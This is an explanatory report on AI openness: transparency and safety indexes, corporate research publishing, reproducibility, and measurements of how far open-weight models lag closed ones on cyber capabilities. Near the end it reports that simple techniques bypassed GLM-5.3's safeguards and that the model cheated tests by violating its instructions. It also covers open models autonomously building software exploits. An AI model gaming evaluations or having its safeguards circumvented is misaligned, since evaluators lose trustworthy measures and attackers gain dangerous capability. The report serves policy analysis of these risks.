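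The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than disclosure. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks seven experts to grade nine companies on safety using 37 indicators in six domains, one of which is information sharing. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute publishes the average grades but keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C reflects general agreement or a split between As and Fs.

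The table compares Anthropic, DeepSeek and Ai2. The numbers and letter grades are the indexes' official results, and the descriptions come from applying each index's criteria to what the developers have released.

| Score | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Ai2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, December 2025 | 46 | 32 | None; it covers only companies |
| AI Safety Index, information sharing, December 2025 | A− | C− | Not graded |
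| AI Safety Index, information sharing, July 2026 | B+ | D− | Not graded |
| Artificial Analysis Openness Index | Low: Claude's weights and training data are private | Middling: R1 has public weights and a published method, but not its training data | 89 for OLMo |
| European Open Source AI Index | Far from its standard | R1 fits the description of "false openness" | Close to its standard |

The two company scores put Anthropic ahead of DeepSeek, while the criteria for models favour DeepSeek. The rankings differ because Anthropic publishes more about its policies and safety work, while DeepSeek releases more of the model itself. A journalist could therefore cite two indexes to call either company "more open".

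Ai2 gets the highest score where it is rated, but the two company indexes leave it out, so readers who look only at those would not learn that a developer had published nearly everything. The choice of models has a similar effect in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The report found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for, though its introduction describes a Swiss consortium that released a model's weights, data and training code. Surveys of the best-known models may therefore include few or none of the full releases that exist.

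A disagreement over xAI and Meta is harder to explain, because both scores measure company disclosure and come from the same month. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave xAI a C for information sharing and Meta a D−. The Foundation Model Transparency Index gave Meta 31 points and xAI 14.

The two groups probably gave weight to different disclosures. In the transparency index, xAI earned three of the four points for explaining how its model should behave, a topic that includes the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot). The institute also values published system prompts and praised Anthropic for them. But the topic is worth only four points in the index, so it added little to xAI's score there.

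By July 2026, xAI's grade for information sharing had dropped to D and Meta's had risen to D+. These grades may partly reflect the companies' willingness to answer questions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that five companies responded to the institute's survey, but xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral did not.

Disclosure is no substitute for safety, because a company can describe its precautions thoroughly without convincing experts that they would work. In July 2026, for example, the institute's reviewers gave Anthropic a B+ for information sharing but a D+ for existential safety, which concerns keeping very advanced AI under control.

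### What a score for a whole institution would need

The Foundation Model Transparency Index includes some questions about the organisation, such as how it is structured, who reviews a model before release and what level of risk would stop the release. But most of the questions concern one flagship model that the company has already released. A company could score well while using a more powerful model internally and saying nothing about it. A score for the institution would have to cover unreleased models, incidents and the reasons for release decisions.

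A measure of openness would also need separate results for artefacts, knowledge, decisions and inspection. Adding the results together assumes that a high score in one area can make up for a low score in another, but a researcher who needs a model's weights cannot use a detailed policy instead.

Scores should record who can see each item. The transparency index already does this in a few places. IBM, for example, earned a point for giving outside parties such as auditors access to its training data. But most indicators count only public disclosure, so evidence that METR saw at Anthropic and could not publish would earn no more than evidence that nobody outside the company had seen. An outside group could scrutinize the evidence only in the first case, even though the public learns equally little from the documents themselves in both.

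Someone would have to check whether the disclosures were accurate. Checking all of them would be expensive, but an inspector with access to the company could check a random sample, as financial auditors do with invoices. If all 20 statements in a sample were accurate, the inspector could be 95% confident that less than about 14% of the company's statements were wrong. The inspector would also need to look for important facts the company had left out, because sampling its statements would not detect them.

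Comparing scores between years requires a stable set of questions. When researchers change the questions, they can score the same companies under both versions for one year to show how much of any change in scores came from the new questions. They could also publish one score based only on public documents and another that includes the company's answers, so that readers could see how much taking part raised its score.

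Finally, researchers would need to test whether a high score predicts anything useful, such as outsiders finding serious faults sooner. If it doesn't, the score may mainly measure how well companies complete questionnaires. With only 13 companies in an edition, this test would probably need several years of results.

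## What AI researchers publish and what they say about sharing

Disclosure scores depend partly on whether a company agrees to answer questions, but outsiders can count its research papers without its help. Papers also describe how researchers built something and what they learned, the area where companies scored lowest in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. AI researchers share far more code and data with their papers than they did ten years ago, but some leading companies have become more reluctant to publish.

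### Companies that publish nothing

In July 2026, Quentin Loisel, Alejandro Sandoval-Lentisco and John Ioannidis posted a preprint about 317 AI companies valued at more than $1 billion. They credited a company with a paper only if it had led the research, not if its employees had merely contributed to a university's project. By this count, 166 of the companies (52%) had no papers, according to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*.

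Among the other companies, sixteen produced 60% of the papers and received 92% of the citations. OpenAI received 39% of the citations, and the Chinese facial-recognition company Megvii received 27%. Each of these two had only eight researchers with five or more papers, although OpenAI employs about 4,500 people.

Ioannidis coined the phrase "stealth research" for companies like Theranos, a blood-testing firm that reached a valuation of $9 billion without a peer-reviewed paper to support its technology, and turned out to be a fraud. Among the AI companies, he and his colleagues found no relationship between valuation and number of papers (correlation 0.017), and concluded that investors rely on other information. But publishing nothing is weaker evidence of a problem in AI than in medicine, because customers can try a chatbot for themselves, and a company that builds its product on somebody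 else's model may have no findings to report.

The sample also leaves out Google, Microsoft and Meta, which are among the biggest publishers. The preprint calls the companies "unicorns", a term that covers only privately held start-ups worth over $1 billion.

A count of papers also misses blog posts, code and weights. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, which compared five AI companies with six American universities. OpenAlex, a free database of research, held no papers from Anthropic. After collecting the research on Anthropic's website, they credited the company with 62 papers and 8,127 citations. Their data also lacked a usable record of OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations and would have raised OpenAI's total of 17,709 by nearly three-quarters.

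### One paper, five counts

Researchers disagree about what makes a paper a company's work, as three other studies illustrate. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, examine 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, trace who paid for about 49,800 papers at ten conferences up to 2022. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) sorts AI preprints on arXiv, the main website for them, by where their authors work.

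A hypothetical paper has four authors. Two of them, including the leader, work at a university, and the other two work at OpenAI. The acknowledgments mention only a government grant.

| Study | Rule | How it counts this paper |
|---|---|---|
| Loisel and colleagues | The company must lead the research | Not OpenAI's |
| Strauss and colleagues | Each institution gets its share of the authors | Half a paper for OpenAI |
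| Coakley and colleagues | One author from industry is enough | An industry paper |
| Gnewuch and Ruas | The acknowledgments must name a company as a funder | Not industry-funded |
| *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* | All authors must come from one sector, or the paper is "mixed" | Mixed |

The funding rule gives the lowest figures for industry, because authors sometimes forget to mention a sponsor and companies often help in other ways, such as lending computing power. The one-author rule gives much higher figures, because a paper by nine academics and one Google employee counts as industrial. At best, then, readers can compare the direction of different studies' results, but not their size.

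### From conferences to preprints

Industry's share of conference papers has fallen by two of these rules. Gnewuch and Ruas found that companies funded 4% of papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Coakley and colleagues found that the share with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021. Both declines began before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the commercial race that followed cannot have started them.

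Companies could have published more papers each year even as their share fell relative to that of universities, because the five conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied grew from 1,206 papers in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024.

Some corporate research has also moved to preprints. Gnewuch and Ruas give the example of Meta's LLaMA, whose technical report appeared only as a preprint. Preprint counts partly support this. AI preprints on arXiv written entirely by industry authors rose from 822 in 2022 to 1,902 in 2024, but their share of all AI preprints there stayed at a little under 6%. Papers by industry and non-industry authors together doubled, though their share fell from about 22% to 19%. These figures are approximate because the authors' workplaces were unknown for about 30% of papers in both years.

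Companies that skip conferences still get attention. Among papers from 2018 to 2022, the median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none. This may partly reflect tools that many researchers use and cite, such as Meta's PyTorch software. Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high impact, compared with 4% of those with other funding, but that comparison is unfair because the threshold was lower for industry. A paper needed 570 citations to count as high-impact if it had industry funding and 893 if it had other funding. The thresholds differ because they are based on each group's h-index, the largest number *h* such that *h* papers have at least *h* citations each, which rises with the size of the group.

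Gnewuch and Ruas warn that authors may correct fewer errors when a company publishes only a preprint or a report on its own website. A technical report can also leave out whatever its publisher prefers to keep private, yet it adds as much to a publication count as a paper that explains everything.

Strauss and colleagues looked at generative AI alone and found that published research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They suggest that DeepMind was withholding work from competitors and had also shifted from pure research towards its product, Gemini. But their data also show a broader decline, in years when both conference papers and preprints were increasing rapidly. Databases often take time to add recent papers, which may explain part of the decline but not why DeepMind's was so much steeper.

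### What the papers share

The papers researchers do publish have become much more open. Coakley and colleagues used a language model to check each paper for seven things that help others repeat an experiment: code, public data, a description of how the data was split for training and testing, pseudocode (an outline of the algorithm), hardware, software versions and experimental settings. They left out theoretical papers, which made up about 8% of the total.

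| Share of experimental papers | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Link to code | 13% | 69% |
| Use public data | 68% | 91% |
| Both | 11% | 64% |
| Neither | 29% | 4% |
| Provide at least five of the seven items | 8% | 43% |

From these figures, Coakley and colleagues estimated how many papers other researchers could reproduce, meaning that they would reach the same conclusions by following the authors' documentation. An earlier study had managed this for 86% of papers with code and public data, and 33% of papers with public data only. In 2024, 64% of papers were in the first group and 27% in the second, so the estimate is:

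0.86 × 64% + 0.33 × 27% ≈ 64%

The same calculation gives 28% for 2014. It counts papers based on private data as if none could be reproduced.

These estimates rest on only 22 attempts. In the earlier study, 6 of 7 attempts succeeded for papers with code, and 5 of 15 for papers without. The true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 49% to 97% with code and from 15% to 58% without. Using the bottom of both ranges gives an estimate of 35% for 2024, and using the top gives 78%. The improvement since 2014 is more certain than the estimate for either year. Provided the rates stayed the same over the decade, the estimate rises by about eight points even if code helps as little as these ranges allow.

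The language model could also only check whether a paper mentioned a link to code, not whether the link worked or the code was complete. In a study published in 2016, researchers tried to run the code from 601 computer science papers and succeeded with fewer than half. The seven items also don't include the model's weights, so readers of a paper that provided all seven might still have to pay to train the model themselves.

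### Did checklists help?

Conferences have tried to improve reproducibility with checklists on which authors say whether they have described their data, code and methods. NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, introduced one in 2019. AAAI and IJCAI followed in 2021 and ICML in 2023. ICLR began encouraging an optional reproducibility statement in 2022.

Coakley and colleagues compared how quickly each of the seven items became more common before and after these changes. Only 15 of the 35 trends (seven items at five conferences) became steeper, slightly fewer than chance alone would produce. Most should have become steeper if the checklists had worked. Code sharing, the most valuable item, was already rising by four to six percentage points a year at all five conferences. After the change, it sped up only at IJCAI, and only slightly.

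This test could easily miss a real effect. Trends flatten as an item becomes nearly universal, as public data has, and ICML had only two years of results after its change. NeurIPS, which has used a checklist longest, also did better than average. Five of its seven trends improved, and the yearly rise in descriptions of hardware went from less than one point to almost 12. A checklist may well prompt authors to describe their hardware, but there is little sign that it leads them to release code they would otherwise have withheld.

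### How papers open up while companies close

Universities write most of the papers, which partly explains the apparent conflict, since average documentation can improve whatever companies do. But papers with industry authors have improved too. In most comparisons, academic papers were better documented than those with an industry author until 2017, and the reverse has been true since 2018. This change came shortly before industry's share of conference papers began to fall.

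Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies now send conferences mainly work that no longer gives them a competitive advantage, so they can document it well. This can make the share of papers with code misleading. Suppose a company completes 100 research projects a year. At first it publishes 60 of them, 30 with code. Some years later it publishes only 20, 16 with code. The share of its papers with code has risen from 50% to 80%, while the number of projects whose code outsiders can use has fallen from 30 to 16.

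This company's published papers are now easier to check, which helps researchers who want to build on them. But the company has withdrawn 40 more projects from outside checking, probably including those closest to its products. Anyone who studied only the published papers would miss these projects and conclude that the company had become more open.

### What companies' safety papers cover

A company's published research can give a distorted picture of its concerns. Strauss and colleagues found that 16% of companies' generative AI papers were about safety and reliability, compared with 12% of universities' papers. Most of this corporate work involved testing models before release or training them to behave as intended.

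Much less of the research concerned what happens once people use the models. A search of titles and abstracts found words associated with high-risk uses and commercial problems in 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic ones. When credit for each paper is divided by each institution's share of its authors, universities produced 53 papers on misinformation and companies produced eight. Universities produced 16 papers on flattery, persuasion and similar behaviour, and companies produced six. None dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

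Companies came closer to universities on false statements and coding errors, publishing 24 papers to the universities' 28. Since universities published more than twice as many papers overall, the subject made up about twice as large a share of the companies' papers. Customers notice when a model invents facts, so a company can benefit from showing that it is working on the problem. It would be harder for a company to benefit from a paper showing that its chatbot makes lonely users dependent.

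Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with catastrophic risks from future AI. Their keyword search probably missed papers that use different terms. More importantly, it could not show whether companies neglect a subject or study it privately. Only the companies have full records of how people use their products, so university researchers cannot fill the gap or find out which is the case.

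### Review before publication

At a company, a finished paper usually has to pass internal review before release. Reviewers can look for customers' data, inventions worth patenting, trade secrets, security risks or claims that could embarrass the company. They may approve the paper, ask for changes, delay it or refuse permission. Like conference reviewers, they ask whether a finding is sound and new, but they also ask whether the company wants other people to know it. Readers see only the papers that pass, not the company's judgments about what to release.

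This review seems to have become stricter. For about a decade, technology companies had recruited academics partly by promising they could keep publishing. In February 2024, Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported that leading AI companies were telling employees to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers. It attributed the change to the commercial race that ChatGPT started.

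Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the *Financial Times* in April 2025 that, according to current and former researchers, Google DeepMind had made its vetting of papers tougher and now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. DeepMind replied that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. Both accounts can be true, because a delayed paper still appears. But companies release new models every few months, so competitors may no longer need the paper by then.

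*Wired* reported in December 2025, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms, such as lost jobs, and that an economist had left over it. OpenAI responded that its economists do rigorous work and that it had expanded their research. If the report is right, this restriction was more serious than DeepMind's delay, because it withheld evidence of job losses that the public needs to judge the product, rather than a training method that would help competitors.

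*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* finds that young, highly cited academics are the most likely to move to industry, and that their papers then tend to become less novel and less influential. They may be doing more routine work, or internal review may be keeping their best work from being published.

### What researchers say

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. A clear majority thought that institutions should review research for potential harm before publishing it. Far more respondents thought that researchers must always share a general description of their methods than thought they must always share a trained model.

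These researchers supported both open science and caution. They wanted colleagues to explain their work, but many did not think colleagues were therefore obliged to share the finished system. Their answers do not show that they supported the rules reported at DeepMind, because the question was about protecting the public from harm rather than protecting an employer from competitors.

The survey took place in 2019, when language models were much less capable and profitable. Most of the people invited did not reply, and those who did may have cared more than average about ethics. The survey is useful as a record of what the field believed before ChatGPT, but opinions may have changed a lot since.

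*A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), by Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, draws on interviews with developers of 14 open language models in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia. They worked in volunteer groups, research institutes, start-ups and large technology companies. Some chose openness to promote open science or give more people access to AI. Others hoped to build up an AI industry in their region or support languages that the leading models handle badly.

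These motives help explain why open projects are organised so differently. Linåker and colleagues identified five forms of organisation, from a model that a single company controls to a volunteer project with a nonprofit sponsor. A company that wants others to adopt its model can develop it privately and publish the result, but a group that wants a model to work well in a neglected language has to involve outsiders much earlier, because it needs native speakers to contribute text and judge the answers.

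Developers collaborated on datasets, tests, software and access to computing power as well as on models. Outsiders may therefore have real influence over the tests that everyone uses but no say over the next model. Interviews reveal such arrangements well, but people tend to describe their own motives favorably, and the sample did not include developers who decided against releasing a model.

### Counting what never appears

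Only insiders know how much research a company withholds. Surveys of published authors do not show this, because they leave out people whose employers never let them publish. If a company's output of papers falls by half, outsiders cannot tell whether it is refusing permission more often or its researchers have moved to product teams and have less to report.

Medicine faced a similar problem with clinical trials, because companies could publish the favourable ones and withhold the rest. Many countries now require researchers to register a trial before it begins, so outsiders can see which trials never produced a published result. AI companies run too many experiments to register each one, and the list would reveal their plans. But a company could publish how many papers its employees submitted for internal review each year, how many it approved, delayed or refused, and whether the reason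 was safety, law or competition. An external evaluator could check the totals without releasing the papers. The totals would still omit work that researchers never wrote up because they expected a refusal.

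## Experiments and measurements on the risk of open weights

Counts of papers and code measure how much AI developers share, but not whether sharing is dangerous. Researchers have studied that question most closely for model weights. Some have run experiments on what models add to people's abilities, and others have measured how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones.

### Marginal risk

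*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging open weights by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add beyond that of closed models or older tools such as web search. For example, a chatbot that explains how to pick a lock adds little danger if any library has a book on the subject.

The added risk of open weights depends on the baseline. An open model that repeats what Wikipedia says about a disease adds no risk compared with the internet. If the baseline is a closed model behind an API, the added risk depends on how well the API's safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed release is safe, because people get around those safeguards too.

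Developers who publish a model's weights can no longer recall the model, monitor its use or keep its safeguards in place. But some monitoring may still be possible when people run the model on a hosting company's computers, since the host knows which model it is running. This could matter for the largest models. Ahmed (2026), in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, notes that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model released in August 2026 by the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai), needs a lot of computing power to run. Many of its users will have to rent that power.

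### Six steps, applied to software flaws

Kapoor and colleagues divide a risk assessment into six steps. The table shows how they applied the steps in 2024 to one threat, the use of AI to find flaws in software.

| Step | What the assessor has to establish | Answer for software flaws in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would misuse the model, and how | Lone hackers, small groups or states would search for flaws automatically |
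| 2. Existing risk | How dangerous the threat is without open models | Attackers already have automated tools, and need only one flaw that works |
| 3. Existing defences | What already protects people | Companies use several layers of protection, search their own software and pay outsiders who report flaws |
| 4. Marginal risk | What evidence shows that open models add danger | No known case of malicious users succeeding with an open model |
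| 5. Ease of defence | How defenders could respond to any added danger | Defenders can use the same models, and know their own systems better |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | What the conclusion depends on | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them |

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) used a six-step framework to assess the marginal risk of open models. It found that the risk was low for automated vulnerability detection in cybersecurity but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People had already adapted open image models to depict particular victims, many of these models run on an ordinary laptop or phone, and there was no practical way to withdraw them.

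Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the framework and found six of them incomplete. The omissions don't make those studies wrong, but they help explain why researchers disagreed so much. One researcher might describe a threat by showing that a language model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, while another addresses existing risk by pointing out that the information is already online.

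The risk that open models will be used to exploit software flaws was judged low. That judgment could change if open models became much better at finding and exploiting flaws, or if defenders no longer had better access than attackers to the best tools. Measurements from 2026 are relevant to both conditions.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Biology is harder to test, because a correct written answer may not help someone who has never worked in a laboratory. By 2025, leading models outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) examined whether such models help beginners do practical laboratory work.

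In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with language models from mid-2025 or with the internet alone. The tasks involved dual-use skills, which can be used for good or harm. Independent judges assessed the results, and the researchers registered their statistical plan before they learned which participants had used the models. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of participants with models and 6.6% of those with only the internet.

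These percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, far too few to show that models made people worse. By a standard calculation, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a ten-point decrease in the completion rate to a seven-point increase, which would roughly double the rate. The trial therefore rules out a very large effect on completing the whole sequence, but a worrying effect is still possible.

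The trial is most useful for showing how far beginners got without a model, which is the "existing risk" in Kapoor and colleagues' second step. It also suggests that a lack of practical skill held beginners back more than a lack of information, and it gives little reason to think that publishing the weights of a mid-2025 model would have let many beginners finish the work.

Open-weight models have since overtaken some of the leading closed models of mid-2025 on general tests, so a result for that generation no longer describes the models people can download. The trial also compared models with the internet, not open models with closed ones, and its participants were beginners. Someone with laboratory training might gain more from a model because they could act on its advice.

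### OpenAI's worst case for gpt-oss

Before releasing the gpt-oss weights in August 2025, OpenAI estimated how dangerous the model could become if someone deliberately made it as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) reports that even this version performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below the "High" danger level of its own risk framework in both fields.

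OpenAI's researchers compared gpt-oss with open-weight models that people could already download. They concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in open models, but would not substantially advance them. These results contributed to the decision to release it.

This was a sensible test, because anyone who wants to misuse an open model can alter its weights. But the comparison with o3 covers only ability. OpenAI can monitor o3's users and ban them, so a somewhat weaker model whose users nobody can monitor may still be more dangerous. OpenAI also had an interest in the result, since it was assessing a product it wanted to release.

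Comparing each new model only with the best existing open model can also make every release look harmless while the total risk grows. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score for general capability. Between December 2025 and April 2026, Chinese labs released DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, in that order. Each scored less than two points above the one before, but the last scored five points above the first. A developer could avoid this problem by also comparing its model with a fixed baseline, such as the open models available in a particular year.

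### How to calculate a lag

If a closed model can already do something dangerous, the time until an open model can do it too matters to anyone preparing a defence. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives a simple formula for this lag:

lag = *D* − *T*

Here *D* is the open model's release date, and *T* is the date a closed model first reached at least the same score.

Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. Two closed models from 2025 had similar scores. GPT-5, released in August, scored 150.0, and Gemini 3 Pro, released in November, scored 153.5. If we consider only these two, the lag is five months, because GPT-5 scored too low to count as a match. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 1.7 points lower, GPT-5 would have been the match and the lag would have been more than eight months. Epoch's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3,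 so chance alone could produce a difference of this size.

An average over several months is less sensitive to such accidents. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. The average gap in score was eight points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In an earlier edition, Epoch had put the lag at three months.

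Other researchers have measured lags for cyberattacks alone. The most detailed results come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. The institute gave models 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, and five attempts at each one. It also tested whether they could carry out long attacks on simulated networks without help. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

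GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On the long attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and because a model may stall for lack of either hacking skill or planning ability. The lag of four to seven months was shorter than the six to ten months AISI had measured through most of 2025.

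CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tested GLM-5.2. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that the newer GLM-5.3 lagged by six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

| Who measured | Skill | Open model | Closed models it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best open models since January 2026 | Varies | 4 months on average |
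| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long cyberattacks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | The best closed models of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

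### Why the figures differ

Whether open models are further behind on hacking than on everything else may depend on the model, because a lab can train a model to be especially good at one thing. Epoch's two figures might suggest that open models are further behind on hacking, but in CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 matched a more recent closed model on cyber tasks than on general ability.

The May figure averages several models and many skills, while the October figure covers one model on one set of skills, so comparing them doesn't show that open models fell further behind. Identifying a trend requires repeated measurements by the same method. AISI's measurements of this kind showed the cyber gap narrowing up to June 2026.

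Closed models also improve in jumps, so the time by which open models lag is a poor guide to how far their capabilities fall short of the best closed ones. In April 2026, AISI measured some of the largest gains it had ever seen, from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. An open model released soon afterwards that matched a February model would have a short lag, but it could be far less capable than the new leaders. yaroslavvb calculated in June that GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind on a general index, but it scored 51 when Claude Fable 5 already scored 60.

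The difference was much larger for exploits, which are programs or techniques that take advantage of a software flaw. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open model from July 2026, on ExploitBench. This benchmark measures how far a model gets towards a working attack, using 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Kimi K3 scored 32%, according to CAISI, while The Decoder put the average for the leading US models at 76%.

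All of these tests have limits. AISI's simulated networks have no staff who respond to an attack, so a model that succeeds there might still fail against a well-defended company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, and thinks it may have slightly underestimated them. Models can also inflate their scores by breaking a test's rules. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by Irregular in which GLM-5.3 succeeded at multistage attacks but violated its instructions in a separate evaluation.

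### What a lag gives defenders

Suppose a new ability to find software flaws appears on January 1 in a model that only selected defenders may use. A software company gets access on February 1 and needs six weeks to find and fix the flaws in its product. It publishes the patch in mid-March. Each month after that, half of the customers who still lack the patch install it.

If an open model with the same ability appears after four months, on May 1, about 35% of customers are still exposed, compared with only 4% if it takes seven months. In this example, a two-week delay after the four months would reduce the exposed share from 35% to 25%. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability.

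Exposure is much higher for equipment that people rarely update. If it takes six months for half of the remaining customers to install the patch, 84% are still exposed after four months and 59% after seven. A company without early access starts looking for flaws on the same day as the attackers, when every customer is still exposed.

A lag of a few months can be long enough to patch software that updates itself, but not a hospital scanner or a factory controller. A patch can also help attackers by drawing attention to the flaw it fixes. In one of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, built an exploit from public information about known flaws. It took eight hours and cost $20.40 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). This makes it more urgent for customers to install patches.

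### The dispute over open weights in 2026

In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft had called on American policymakers to promote open-weight models. By August 3, their letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had more than 270 signatories, including Meta, Google and OpenAI but not Anthropic. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, interprets the letter as an attempt to prevent US restrictions on open weights.

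The signatories argue that open models give start-ups, universities and public bodies access to advanced AI without the cost of training it, and let customers keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. They admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since nobody can control them after release and modified versions are hard to trace. But they say a ban would be the wrong response, because defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They also say that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that concentrating AI in a few companies means a failure at one of them would affect everyone.

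In September, Anthropic raised the opposite concern in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do, though it can also help defenders. In April, Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. The paper argues that the defenders' head start is now over, because GLM-5.3 can also build complete exploits on its own and Z.ai released it without meaningful safeguards. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on.

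*Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who doubts that wide access necessarily favours defenders, with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more open models.

All of these companies have money at stake:

- **Anthropic** sells access to closed models, which compete with cheaper open ones, and Ahmed notes that it is planning to sell shares to the public.
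- **Nvidia** sells the chips that people need to run open models.
- **Microsoft** rents out computing power, and can host models that other companies have paid to train.
- **Z.ai** sells access to GLM-5.3 through its own API, so publicity for the free weights can bring it paying customers.

OpenAI's signature is harder to explain, because most of its leading models are closed. Fortune (2026) questioned whether the big AI companies' support for open models was genuine. But commercial interest is only a reason to check a claim, and some of Anthropic's claims have outside support. Twelve days before Anthropic's report, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. AISI had found that safeguards barely interfered with its tests of earlier open models.

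The comparison with Mythos Preview is more doubtful. According to Kumari, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, against 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. This is effectively a tie, especially since the models tried the same 41 flaws repeatedly. (These figures seem to count only finished exploits, so they aren't comparable with Kimi K3's 32%, which reflects partial progress.) But Epoch's lag of six to seven months puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Both results could be right if GLM-5.3 is unusually good at building exploits and weaker at other parts of hacking. The risk would then depend partly on which skill attackers lack most.

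These tests change the fourth step of Kapoor and colleagues' assessment, because there is now strong evidence that an open model can do something dangerous. They do not show that criminals have successfully used an open model this way, which is the evidence Kapoor and colleagues looked for in 2024. They also do not settle who should have the capability. Anthropic's approach helps the defenders it selects, but a small company that is not invited may have to rely on a model it can download.

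*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* observes that the GLM-5.3 release gave arguments to both sides of the debate over open models. Supporters could point to Z.ai's two weeks of safety testing with chosen partners. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying the release of weights. Critics could reply that two weeks is short and that the release is permanent.

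### Measured benefits

The July letter makes many claims about the benefits of open weights but gives no measurements. Kapoor and colleagues also argue for most of the benefits from the properties of open models, without measuring how large they are. Cost is the easiest to measure. AISI compared open and closed models on hacking tasks that both solved every time:

| Open model | Cost per task | Closed model of similar ability | Cost per task |
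|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 |

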